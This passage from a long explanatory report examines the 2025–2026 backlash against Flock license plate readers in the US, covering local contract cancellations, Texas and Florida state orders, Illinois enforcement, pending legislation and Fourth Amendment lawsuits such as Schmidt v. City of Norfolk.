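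Oxford, Ohio, considered keeping its cameras but cutting access from 2,215 agencies to those in surrounding counties. The council voted 6 to 1 to drop them instead. WYSU reported that Councilmember Bill Snavely trusted the city's own police but worried about what other departments would do with the data. Under the proposal, neighboring departments would still have had access.

In Santa Cruz, city staff were drafting contract amendments when councilmembers stopped the work and urged the city to explore other vendors. They wrote that the risk "cannot be adequately mitigated under the current vendor relationship and federal administration," according to Lookout Santa Cruz. In August 2026, Tempe stopped sharing data automatically with other agencies and opened a transparency portal, then shut the whole system down on August 26, Gioino reported.

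These councils seem to have disagreed less about what the rules should be than about whether anyone could enforce them. By August 2026, officials had read about settings that changed without notice and filters that accepted nonsense, so new safeguards promised by the same company could do little to reassure them. In Frankfort, Kentucky, where commissioners voted unanimously not to renew, one said they could not trust "the parameters that another company puts in place for us."

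Reform probably fails less often than these examples suggest. The Institute for Justice counts cancellations, but no comparable list exists of places that tightened their rules and kept their cameras. Decisions to keep cameras under tighter rules also get less news coverage.

### Reform or removal

The first argument for reform is that removing every camera also ends uses that few people oppose. In *How to Pump the Brakes*, an earlier version of its campaign guide, the ACLU does not generally object to checking plates against lists of stolen cars or for Amber Alerts, provided that the lists are accurate and police don't concentrate the cameras in poor or minority neighborhoods. Canceling one contract also sets no rules for the next vendor, whereas an ordinance like the ACLU's would apply to every vendor. The Institute for Justice tracks cancellations but argues mainly for a warrant requirement.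 One of its lawyers, Michael Soyfer, predicts that abuse will continue "until we implement robust safeguards."

Flock's chief executive has also called for "compromise" between privacy and safety. The company's August changes address several complaints, and a department that adopts every change will have a less intrusive system than it had in 2025.

Supporters of removal reply that each safeguard relies on an officer to enter the reason for a search, a supervisor to read the log or a company to run the settings, and that each of them has already failed once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2025, after an earlier round of changes, that feature updates could not make plate readers safe. The ACLU calls making a mass surveillance system fully protect civil liberties "a difficult, if not impossible task," especially for a company whose business depends on sharing data widely. Officials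 in Cave Creek, Arizona, decided that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once the data left the town's jurisdiction.

Limits are also easier to reverse than a removal. If the cameras are still up, a later council can lengthen the retention period or reopen sharing at a single meeting. To reverse a removal, it would have to find the money, sign a contract and reinstall the cameras, which gives residents more time to notice.

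The strongest reform would be to check plates against a short, accurate hot list and delete all other scans within minutes, as New Hampshire requires. This would leave no travel history for officers to browse, federal agencies to request or hackers to steal. Mistaken alerts and misuse of the hot list would remain, but those are much smaller problems. The ACLU says many companies sell locally focused systems.

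But police departments value plate readers largely for searching past records. A detective investigating a burglary reported in the morning wants to know which cars passed during the night, and a system that keeps records for only three minutes won't have those records. Keeping them longer would help the detective, but each extra day also adds to the travel history of everyone else who drove past.

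## State governments: funding freezes, road permits and audits

New Hampshire's three-minute limit applies to every police department in the state, regardless of local policy. American cities and counties get their powers from their state, so a legislature can ban plate readers statewide, regulate them, or stop cities from banning them. Governors and state agencies also have considerable influence without a new law, because they award grants, control the highways and run police forces with their own cameras.

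In the last days of August 2026, two Republican governors moved to restrict license plate readers. Greg Abbott of Texas cut off state money for them. Four days later, Ron DeSantis's administration in Florida withdrew permission to put them along state highways. Neither order applied to most of the cameras in its state.

### Texas: one dollar per insurance policy

In 2023, with catalytic converter theft rampant in Texas, the legislature voted unanimously to raise an annual fee on car insurance by $1 to fight it. Lawmakers named the bill for Darren Almendarez, a Harris County deputy whom converter thieves had shot dead. The fee is now $5 per vehicle, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Revenue Object 3206*. The extra dollar has raised an estimated $81 million, and the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a small state agency, decides how to spend much of it. The governor appoints six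 of the agency's seven board members.

The authority asked police departments what would help most, and they ranked plate readers well ahead of overtime and training. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the authority later committed at least $30 million to at least 3,200 Flock cameras, about a quarter of the 13,000 that DeFlock had mapped in the state. About 2,000 were for local police. The rest were for the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police, under a three-year, $15.9 million contract. The reporters reconstructed the spending from the authority's meeting records and the papers of 101 city councils and county commissions. They found no clear record of what 124 of the authority's 234 grants bought, so the real total is probably higher.

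The grants paid for most or all of the cameras in some cities. Cibolo, a city of 36,000 near San Antonio, went from 11 cameras to 52. The authority paid for all 165 of Laredo's cameras and all 150 of El Paso's.

Lawmakers said they did not know the bill would fund plate readers. Carol Alvarado, the Democratic senator who wrote it, told the Tribune, "I did not have that in mind when we passed the bill." Brian Harrison, a Republican representative, said he would have voted against it. The spending may still have been lawful. The Texas *Transportation Code* broadly defines the kind of theft the authority deals with as vehicle burglary or theft for financial gain, and a plate reader is plainly a tool against that.

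The authority also has better evidence than most supporters of the cameras. Its chair, Laredo police chief Miguel Rodriguez, points out that converter thieves work fast, few people see them, and their vehicle is often the only lead. By the authority's count, 62,000 searches in 2025 led to about 1,660 cleared converter cases, or one for every 37 searches. Although the count doesn't show how many of those cases detectives would have cleared without the cameras, it links the searches to results for a specific crime in a specific year.

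But police also used the cameras to investigate other crimes. A Dallas sergeant told the board that his department, working with the Department of Homeland Security, had used them to build a "pattern of life assessment" of a fugitive wanted for making cocaine.

### State cameras in towns that had refused them

A city council can't keep a camera off a state highway if the state wants one there. At a meeting in April 2026, Rodriguez suggested using that power against places that "do not want Flock." He said the authority could work with DPS to put cameras on the state's right-of-way, "and there's nothing that they can tell us."

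Sharon Jones, a DPS major who then sat on the board, had described the project more sympathetically a month earlier. She said many local departments wanted cameras on state highways but had no authority to install them, so the state was doing it "for the locals." Both descriptions can be true, since the state can install a camera that a city's police chief wants and its council opposes.

Austin is the clearest example of a council losing control this way. The city's own program kept records for seven days. The state police cameras later installed along Austin's major roads keep them for a year, according to the campaign site Ban the Cams (*Austin rejected license plate readers. DPS has brought them back*, 2026). KEDT reported that Austin's police have no direct access to Flock's database, but that the state police share some data with them in joint investigations.

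The state network was also more open than DPS had said. In July 2026 DPS told The Texas Tribune that only agencies with signed agreements could use its Flock data, and 206 Texas agencies had one. The Tribune then reviewed the searches for June and found that 3,075 agencies, 2,679 of them outside Texas, had run about 615,000. More than 58,000 of these searches were for "traffic infractions," such as running a stop sign, and 111 mentioned immigration enforcement.

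Many of the out-of-state searches covered the whole country, like those in the local logs. The sheriff's office in Coweta County, Georgia, the heaviest out-of-state user, said all its searches were national. DPS said agencies without agreements could look up only specific, full plates. After the Tribune's questions, DPS said it would end those agencies' access.

### The freeze and what it closed

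On the night of August 27, 2026, while the Tribune was preparing to publish its investigation, Abbott ordered state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras. More than $10.9 million in 2027 grants to local agencies had been meant for Flock cameras and software.

El Paso announced a week later that it would stop using all 150 of its cameras. Dallas police canceled 321 of their more than 600 cameras, effective September 15. The department said it was complying with the governor's directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding* (2026). But the directive stopped only state funding, and cities could still pay for cameras themselves, as Axios noted in *Dallas "cancels" most Flock cameras amid blowback* (2026). At the usual price, keeping the 321 cameras would have cost Dallas between $800,000 and $960,000 a year.

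Without the grants, these cities had to decide whether to pay for the cameras themselves. El Paso gave up its whole network. Dallas gave up about half of its cameras and kept the rest, calling them "an important investigative tool," according to KERA News' *Dallas Police Department to stop using more than 300 of its Flock* (2026). Police in Killeen, which had 76 grant-funded cameras, were still waiting for the state to explain the order.

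El Paso and Dallas together have 471 cameras, under 4% of the estimated total in Texas. Many of the others never depended on the state. For example, Simpson (2026) reported in *Flock cameras face growing backlash across Texas counties* that the Harris County sheriff's office manages 480 cameras in 20 networks around Houston, and that utility districts and neighborhood associations own most of those networks. The county's own contract runs until June 2027.

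Abbott's office said most of the money for cities' cameras came from the federal government. Abbott left local officials to decide whether to unplug cameras the state had already bought.

The state police stopped adding cameras but kept using at least 940. Runnels (2026) reports in *Texas freezes installation of Flock cameras along state roads* that in September the Texas Department of Transportation stopped issuing permits for any brand of plate reader along state roads, including cameras it had approved but that were not yet installed. The freeze blocked Rodriguez's plan for new cameras in reluctant towns but changed nothing in Austin, where the cameras were already up.

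Flock offered a few cities 90 days without payments, hoping state funding would return after the November election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Flock Camera Grant Ban Bill Filed* (2026). But Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had attacked Abbott over the cameras, beat him with 56% of the vote, as Radcliffe (2026) reported in *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*. Hinojosa has said the state-funded cameras "shouldn't be standing," though she would accept state police cameras for security along the border.

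### Florida: permits on state highways

Florida's order was a one-page memo dated August 31, 2026, and signed by Will Watts, an assistant secretary at the state transportation department. The department revoked every permit for plate readers on the right-of-way of the state highway system and stopped issuing new ones. Agencies had 30 days to remove their cameras, after which the department would remove them. The memo cited a "recent exponential increase in deployments" and reports of misuse, according to The Next Web. The order covered every brand, so police couldn't avoid it by changing vendors.

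Herrington (2026), in *Florida Becomes First State to Remove Flock Cameras From State Roads*, describes the order as a national first, but its reach was clearly narrow. DeSantis said that 98% of Florida's plate readers stood on local roads or private property, where the department's rules don't apply, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras are officially banned on state roads in Florida* (2026). If that figure is right, the order removed one camera in 50, though DeSantis was arguing for further action and had reason to stress how much remained. In *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026), Rindala Alajaji and Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation list city streets, county roads, driveways and shopping center parking lots among the places the order didn't cover.

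Some sheriffs went further than the memo required. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in Jacksonville, stopped using plate readers throughout Duval County, though he called them "an enormously valuable investigative tool." The sheriffs' offices in Franklin, Liberty and Putnam counties also stopped using them. These decisions could easily have ended more surveillance than the order did, because they covered local roads too.

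A memo is also easy to withdraw, and the next administration could start issuing permits again after DeSantis's term ends in January 2027. According to *Florida puts license plate cameras on the clock* (Saunders, 2026), DeSantis had said that the legislature would need to act, and politicians in both parties were calling for broader restrictions by early September.

### Illinois: an audit and two terminations

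Illinois had acted a year earlier by enforcing an existing law that forbids police to share plate records for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations. In June 2025 the Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, whose office registers the state's vehicles, began investigating after it emerged that police in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, had shared data with the Texas officers in the abortion case. That August, his office determined that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data.

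Flock announced on August 25 that it had paused its "limited pilots" with federal immigration and homeland security agencies. Evanston, which borders Chicago to the north, ended its contract anyway and told the company to remove its 19 cameras, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*.

Flock took down 15 of the cameras in early September and then put cameras back up, some near the old positions and some of a different model. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter. According to The Next Web, towns in Massachusetts and Oregon have also reported that Flock reinstalled cameras after they canceled their contracts, so the poles are worth checking for a few weeks after a contract ends.

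Oak Park, a suburb west of Chicago, also dropped Flock in 2025. Its decision was less directly tied to the state's finding than Evanston's was, and pressure from residents probably mattered at least as much.

An official finding that a vendor broke the law helps a council because members no longer have to choose between the company's account and its critics'. But a state can make such a finding only if it has a law that applies and someone willing to check whether the vendor followed it. The Illinois finding didn't require any city to drop Flock, and police in Monmouth, in the west of the state, were still customers in October 2026.

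### Laws passed, vetoed and stalled

A state law usually stays in force after the governor who signed it leaves office. Virginia's plate reader law, in force since July 2025, requires police to delete most records after 21 days and bans sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies. Washington's law, which the governor signed in March 2026, also sets a 21-day limit and forbids using the data for immigration enforcement.

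Both laws also closed public access to records that campaigners had been using: network audits in Virginia and camera images in Washington. Washington's law also saved Everett's program. Stop Flock's *Open Records Laws Reveal ALPRs' Sprawling Surveillance* summarizes an Electronic Frontier Foundation analysis that found seven states, including Washington, had passed or proposed laws blocking access to plate reader data.

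A 21-day limit is a maximum, so a city can choose a shorter period or do without cameras. Bridgewater, Virginia, canceled its contract more than a year after the state's rules took effect. Where a state sets no limit, police can keep records for much longer. Simpson reported that Dallas police planned to keep theirs for a year even after Flock cut its default to seven days.

California has barred its police from sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies since 2016, but it has no general limit on how long local departments can keep the data. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 274, which would have required them to delete most records within 60 days. He argued that the limit could hamper investigations. The bill would have changed little for departments using Flock's standard settings, which then kept records for 30 days, but more for departments using other systems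 that kept them longer. A stricter law would also have needed enforcement, since the sharing ban had not stopped police in other states from accessing San Francisco's records.

In the year from June 2024, local and out-of-state police searched Denver's Flock data more than 1,400 times on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to logs that SlashGear reviewed. A 2026 bill to require warrants and restrict sharing still stalled in Colorado's legislature, leaving each city to set its own rules.

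Texas lawmakers have filed four bills for the session that begins in January 2027. Alvarado said in August that she had no plans to change the grant rules, but she now wants to ban the grants for roadside plate readers, as Runnels (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose banning Flock camera grants by Texas agency*. A bill by John Bucy, an Austin Democrat, would ban public agencies from using plate readers at all. Bills by Mary González, a Democrat from near El Paso, and Harrison would require a warrant for each search. Harrison's bill would also allow the cameras only in investigations of violent crime.

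The González bill would also specify which plate reader records are public. In the same state, North Richland Hills billed a Flock critic $2.3 million up front for camera records, according to Bot Mutiny.

Bucy's ban would override councils as thoroughly as Rodriguez's highway plan did. Dallas and Kyle would lose the cameras they both chose to keep in September. Campaigners who defend a council's right to reject cameras would have to explain why it shouldn't also be free to keep them. They could argue that network searches affect drivers in other towns, who have no vote in Dallas or Kyle, but that argument supports limits on sharing at least as well as it supports a ban. State law can also work against opponents of the cameras, and Milwaukee council members complain that Wisconsin's 2023 law does.

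Flock said in response to both governors that it supported "thoughtful legislation" with privacy protections. The company has an obvious interest in a law regulating the cameras rather than banning them, though some of its critics also want such a law.

### Congress

Federal action had not gone beyond inquiries and proposals. In July 2026 Keith Self, a Texas Republican in the House, proposed requiring federal agents, including postal inspectors, to get a warrant before using Flock data, The Texas Tribune reported. The proposal would not restrict local police, who run most of the searches. Unless the final law covered requests made through them, a federal agent could still ask a sheriff's deputy to run a plate.

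Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of Flock on August 26 and gave the company until September 8 to hand over documents. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said he would introduce legislation against the use of AI for mass surveillance.

If Abbott's office is right about where cities get their money, Congress could do more through grants than through Self's bill. It could refuse to pay for plate readers, as Texas did, or pay only for systems that delete records quickly.

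### Who moved first

In Texas, several local governments decided to end their programs before the governor announced his freeze. Austin let its program lapse in June 2025. Bandera's council voted to cancel on May 12, 2026, according to the Bandera Bulletin's *Flowers proposes banning phones, cameras* (2026). By August 24, Hood and Guadalupe counties and the cities of Lago Vista and Magnolia had ended their contracts. Pflugerville and Wylie followed on August 25, two days before the freeze. Opponents won in Bandera and Hood County even though both had received state grants for their cameras.

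In a radio interview the morning after the order, Abbott described cities and counties canceling contracts as part of a "crackdown" across the state.

Abbott probably acted that Thursday because the Tribune was asking his office about the $30 million. A grand jury had also indicted the Lufkin officer that Monday, and Hinojosa had released an advertisement the same week blaming Abbott for the cameras. The local campaigns don't explain the date, but without months of local opposition, the grants might have seemed like routine police spending, as they had since 2023.

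The evidence for Florida is weaker. DeSantis had approved millions of dollars for plate readers before turning against them, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis bans license plate readers on state roads* (2026). Alajaji and Schwartz credit "years of pushback from local advocates" for both states' orders, but their organization took part in that campaign. Still, the national timing supports their claim. At least 30 localities had switched off their cameras or canceled contracts by February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Neither governor acted until six months later.

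In Illinois, the state's investigation came before Evanston's termination, so the state influenced the city. States began to influence cities in Texas and Florida too after the governors acted. El Paso shut down its cameras because the grants had stopped. In Jacksonville, Waters cited both the state's order and residents' worries, and didn't say which had mattered more.

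## Lawsuits and the question of a warrant

While the governors of Texas and Florida chose to restrict plate readers, a court ruling could also bind officials who want to keep searching freely, including sheriffs and state police whom a city council can't control. But so far, American judges have mostly let police search plate reader records without a warrant. A federal judge in Oklahoma ruled differently in October 2026, and by then cases had reached three federal appeals courts.

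### When looking becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures." Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge or magistrate can issue one only if there is probable cause and the police specify what they want to search. But much of what police look at is not legally a "search," and the Constitution doesn't require them to have a warrant or a reason to look at it. Most of the lawsuits over plate readers depend on whether using them counts as a search.

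Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court has asked whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The justices held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads, since anyone can watch a car go by. They left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance would need a different rule.

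In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car for four weeks with a GPS device. The Supreme Court ruled against them because attaching the device was a trespass, but five justices signed separate opinions that treated long-term tracking itself as a search.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied that view to cell phones. Phone companies had given police 127 days of cell tower records for a robbery suspect's phone, showing an average of 101 locations a day. No police department could have followed someone that closely for four months or reconstructed those movements afterward without such records. The Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements," and that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search.

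A plate reader falls between the beeper and the phone. It photographs only cars on public roads, but it records every one that passes, and police can look back through the records later. Hardly anyone argues that a single photograph of a passing car is a search, so the dispute is over how many it takes to amount to a record of someone's life.

### Norfolk: 475 photographs

Lee Schmidt, a Navy veteran, and Crystal Arrington, a health care worker, sued Norfolk, Virginia, in October 2024 with lawyers from the Institute for Justice. The city had 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas and near freeway ramps. The two drivers wanted an injunction to stop the city from using the cameras to track them.

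The lawsuit produced unusually good figures on how often such a network photographs one person's car. Between February 19 and July 2, 2025, Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt's vehicle about 475 times, or roughly 3.5 times a day, and Arrington's about 325 times, or roughly 2.4 times a day. Norfolk keeps records for 21 days, so a search for Schmidt's plate would have returned about 74 sightings. The city thought the counts were too high because one camera can photograph a car twice within seconds, while the plaintiffs thought they were too low because they left out pictures in which the software had not read the whole plate.

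On January 27, 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. He first found that the plaintiffs could challenge the collection and storage of the pictures, because the cameras constantly photographed their cars. They could not challenge searches of the database, because police had never looked up either plate outside the lawsuit and the plaintiffs had no reason to expect that they would.

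Campaigners face a serious obstacle in court because a resident whom police have never looked up can challenge only the collection of the pictures. Each picture shows something in plain view, so that challenge is harder to win than one against a lookup.

Davis also considered what a search of the database could reveal, and still ruled for Norfolk. He compared the city's cameras with the phone records in *Carpenter* and with a Baltimore surveillance program. Planes had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day, and the police contractor kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but an analyst could follow a dot from place to place. In 2021, a narrow majority of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states, held that looking through those images was a search.

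Norfolk's cameras recorded far less. The suspect's phone in *Carpenter* had produced 30 to 50 times as many locations a day. When the cameras caught a plaintiff's car more than once in a day, the sightings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and several miles apart. They seldom showed where a trip began or ended, although both plaintiffs' cars were among the 5% that the cameras recorded most often. Davis compared the system to covering each of the Baltimore photographs with a black sheet of paper that had 75 holes in it.

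The judge accepted that a network of plate readers could become too intrusive, but he declined to say how many cameras that would take. On whether Norfolk's network had reached that point, he wrote "not today." In a footnote, he suggested that a city with cameras on one street corner after another might get a different result. Flock's chief executive has described wanting "a Flock camera on every street corner," according to the plaintiffs' appeal brief, *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026).

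Davis's numerical comparison with the phone records is fair, but his test is harder to defend. He asked whether the cameras captured all or nearly all of a person's movements. Seventy-four sightings in three weeks fall far short of that, but they could still show where someone worships or whose house they visit every Friday. Davis replied that an ordinary police camera outside a church also shows who attends, and that nobody considers it unconstitutional. But that camera doesn't come with a database of the same people's movements across the rest of the city.

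### The appeal

Schmidt and Arrington filed a notice of appeal on February 25, 2026. Their lawyers argue that *Carpenter* never required a complete record of anyone's movements. They say a court applying it should ask whether the technology can reveal intimate habits, whether it avoids the costs that limit human surveillance, and whether it lets police reconstruct the past. Norfolk pays $2,500 a year per camera, less than it costs to have an officer watch an intersection for a few weeks.

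The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the police. Norfolk's chief told the council in 2023 that it would be hard to drive any distance without encountering a camera. In one criminal case, an officer testified to using Flock records to reconstruct a suspect's route and disprove the suspect's account of it. Officers can fill some gaps in the Flock records with video from other cameras. The department also has access to 43 Flock cameras in Norfolk owned by others, including home improvement stores and a university.

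The lawyers also argue from history. The framers of the Fourth Amendment objected to general warrants, which let officials search people without suspecting them of anything in particular. In the brief, the lawyers compare a database of every driver's movements, open to every officer, to a modern general warrant.

Groups from different political camps support the appeal. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a joint brief for the plaintiffs on April 20, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*. EPIC (2026), a privacy research group, filed its own the same day. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) also asks the appeals judges to reverse the ruling. The federal government had supported the city in the lower court.

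In June, while the appeal was pending, the U.S. Supreme Court changed the law in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had obtained two hours of a bank robbery suspect's phone locations from Google, and the government argued that such a short period revealed too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected any exception for short periods. She reasoned that police were choosing their two hours from an all-encompassing database, so the small amount they took did little to limit their power.

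That reasoning helps the Norfolk plaintiffs, because police also choose what they want from a much larger store of plate records. But Kagan distinguished the old beeper case partly because it involved only public roads, where a car is in plain view, whereas people carry phones indoors. Norfolk can quote that passage. The majority didn't decide how the rule applies to a technology that records everyone, but only on public roads.

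The Fourth Circuit had issued no reported ruling in the Norfolk case by early December 2026. In late November the local paper was still reporting new details about police searches from the appeal, according to Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026). The court must also finish the *Chatrie* case, and may want to settle how far that decision reaches before ruling on Norfolk.

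### Fifty sightings in Oklahoma

Police have searched for criminal defendants, so these defendants avoid the problem the Norfolk plaintiffs faced. They can ask a judge to suppress the evidence, which means keeping it out of the trial.

One Fourth Amendment challenge succeeded in Oklahoma in October 2026. A sheriff's deputy had looked up a passing car, apparently only because it had a California plate, Judge Sara Hill wrote. The search returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and suppressed the results, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment* (Rowe, 2026) reports that she also suggested courts may need to reconsider older precedents as surveillance technology advances.

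Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, about half the rate at which Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt, so the number of photographs can't explain why the two judges disagreed. Hill reviewed a search that a deputy had run, with results from more than one state, while Davis reviewed one city's cameras and two people whom nobody had searched for. The Oklahoma case also shows the purpose of a warrant, since no judge would have found probable cause in an out-of-state plate.

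Flock said the decision went against "the overwhelming weight of authority," including other recent rulings in Oklahoma, and expected an appeal to overturn it. The company was right that most courts had ruled the other way. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York had found that "nearly every court" to consider the question had decided that using the readers was not a search. Another federal court agreed a year later, according to Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026).

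In late November an Alabama defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, asked for the same result as in Oklahoma. Judge Bill Lewis refused, finding Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He wrote that a camera captures only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road, and that courts must not speculate about what Flock might do in the future. Although "snapshot" describes a single record well, it is a poor description of fifty records in a row.

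In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the law professor Tokson (2026) is more optimistic about the plaintiffs' chances and sees recent federal and state decisions turning against the police. The article appeared two weeks before the Alabama ruling. Federal trial judges also don't have to follow one another's rulings, so for now a judge in Alabama can uphold the same kind of search that a judge in Oklahoma finds unlawful.

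### The Sixth and Seventh Circuits

The Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind every federal trial court in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, is considering the case of a man named Sturdivant, whom police arrested after a series of robberies around Cleveland. Officers knew the make, model and color of the robber's car from security video, but not its plate number. They ran an open-ended search of two plate reader databases and found Sturdivant's car near the scenes, according to *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026).

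The Ohio trial judge allowed the evidence because anyone could have seen the plate and because the records left long stretches of Sturdivant's movements unknown. But the judge conceded "serious doubt" about the point at which police would need a warrant.

A warrant rule would be harder to apply to this kind of search than to the Oklahoma one. The Cleveland officers could not name a particular car, so any warrant would have had to cover the records of many innocent drivers. *Chatrie* involved a similar warrant, for every phone near the bank, and the Supreme Court let the appeals court decide whether that warrant was valid.

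According to *Chicago appeals court to weigh in* (Bilyk, 2026), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, was about to take up a challenge to the Illinois State Police's readers in September 2026. As in Norfolk, the drivers who sued can challenge the photographing of their plates but not searches that nobody has run on them. The trial judge ruled against them in 2025, reasoning that knowing which parts of an expressway someone uses reveals much less than following their phone.

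If the appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court is more likely to take a case. Its review could add another year or more, and drivers in different states might have different rights in the meantime.

### San Jose and the state constitution

Plaintiffs can avoid some of these federal precedents by relying on a state constitution, which can protect more privacy than the Fourth Amendment. San Jose, California, faces lawsuits over its cameras, including one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU of Northern California filed in state court in November 2025. The two groups argue that the California constitution, which names privacy as a right, requires police to get a warrant before searching the city's records.

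The San Jose case is also stronger on the facts. When the groups sued, the city had nearly 500 cameras and kept records for a year. A driver recorded as often as Schmidt was in Norfolk would have had about 1,300 records on file, compared with 74 under Norfolk's 21-day limit. Police in San Jose and elsewhere in California had searched the database nearly four million times in about a year.

A win under the state constitution would apply only in California, but the US Supreme Court generally can't overturn a state court's interpretation of its own constitution. A city could weaken the plaintiffs' factual case by shortening its retention period, although that would be a gain for them.

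### What police would have to do if they lost

If they succeeded, most of the cases would require police to get a warrant before searching past records. A detective who wanted a suspect's movements over the past month would have to persuade a judge first, except in an emergency such as a kidnapping. The cameras would stay up, and hot list alerts would probably continue, since an alert about a stolen car reveals only one location at one moment.

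The Norfolk plaintiffs want a much broader ruling, that collecting the pictures is itself a search. A city can't get a warrant for every car that passes a camera, so it would have to switch its readers off or change them so that they no longer tracked people, perhaps by deleting nearly everything within minutes. Judges may hesitate to rule that broadly, because it would shut down a system that thousands of police departments use.

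Even if a court finds a plate reader search unconstitutional, it may still admit the evidence. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can often use evidence from an unconstitutional search if police reasonably believed it was lawful. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found a violation but admitted the evidence under this exception. Because most courts still approve plate reader searches, police can plausibly claim good faith, though that claim would weaken if an appeals court ruled against them.

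The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a homeowners' association could keep its cameras however the courts rule, although police might need a warrant to search its records. A council can adopt a warrant rule for its own officers without waiting for these cases to be decided.

### Cumberland and suits for damages

Someone harmed by police can sue for money without settling the warrant question, as in the Cumberland, Rhode Island, suit over an arrest that began with a Flock photo. Such a claim usually depends on whether officers had probable cause for the arrest. A picture of a car doesn't show who was driving it, so police who relied on little else may have trouble defending the arrest.

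Individual officers can often claim immunity from these suits, and under federal civil rights law a city pays only if its own policy or custom caused the harm. If the plaintiff won, a court would award money but would not normally order the cameras taken down. In Cumberland, the council ordered their removal.

Such a case helps campaigners because a woman whom police arrested by mistake has plainly been harmed, while Schmidt and Arrington had to explain why seemingly harmless photographs of law-abiding drivers were an injury. But campaigners can't plan a campaign around a wrongful arrest, and the plaintiff may reasonably prefer a quiet settlement to a public fight over surveillance.

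### Slow, expensive and sometimes useful anyway

The Norfolk case is more than two years old and has no final decision. In San Diego, by comparison, opponents of plate readers got from a committee vote to a shutdown in under four weeks. The evidence in the Norfolk appeal fills more than 2,200 pages and includes expert reports from both sides. Few local groups could pay for such a case, so they depend on organizations such as the Institute for Justice, which represents its clients for free and chooses cases that might set a precedent. Winning plaintiffs can usually recover legal fees from the city, but only after the case ends.

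A test case can also make later challenges harder to win. If the Fourth Circuit rules for Norfolk, its decision will bind federal trial courts in five states, whereas earlier losses there were rulings by single judges that other judges did not have to follow.

The suit has already produced useful information, though. Virginia closed its network audits to records requests in July 2025, but a plaintiff can still demand documents and question officials under oath. The Institute for Justice learned through the suit that nobody in the Norfolk department had looked at its audit files until May 2025. One officer had repeatedly given "protestor identification" as the reason for a search. The department had found two cases of misuse, neither through an audit. In Washington State, cameras were switched off within months because of the records rulings, which didn't decide whether police need a warrant.

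The January 2026 loss does not seem to have slowed local campaigns. Most of the cancellations came afterwards, including a large number in August. Virginia's campaigners had the most reason to be discouraged, but *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back* (Falayi, 2026) reports that by mid-August people from Norfolk to Fairfax County were publicly opposing the cameras and some elected leaders had taken notice. Bridgewater canceled the next month. The ruling may have reassured some officials who wanted to keep their cameras, but its effect can't be measured separately because reports of misuse and immigration searches were spreading at the same time.

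One reason is that Davis decided only that the Constitution allowed Norfolk's cameras, so a council member could agree with his opinion and still vote to take the cameras down. He also wrote that experiments with police technology work best with public input and limits set by elected bodies.

Norfolk itself has not done so. The city signed a five-year agreement for 172 cameras in January 2023, at about $430,000 a year, so the agreement may not expire until 2028. Opponents rallied in October 2026 to demand that the city cancel it sooner, according to WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract* (2026).

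## How much of the camera network has actually gone

Most of the places that were renting plate readers when the backlash began still have them, including Norfolk. About 280 local governments canceled a plate reader contract between June 2025 and late October 2026. That is roughly one in 20 of the communities Flock says it serves, and probably a similar share of its cameras.

### Two trackers and their rules

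As of October 22, 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026) had listed 284 cancellations since the start of 2025. By about the end of August 2026, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California, had counted 214 since 2021, 165 of them in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026).

The institute's count leaves out governments that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and covers institutions as well as cities, counties and sheriffs.

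Under the institute's rule, Richmond, Virginia, counts even though its contract runs until July 2027, but Lebanon, Ohio, doesn't. In September Lebanon's council rejected a motion to terminate its contract, then voted 6 to 1 for a pause while staff checked whether the city could avoid paying $60,000 for the final year. The city disabled its 20 cameras and began covering them with bags the next day, according to Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian group that campaigns against the cameras.

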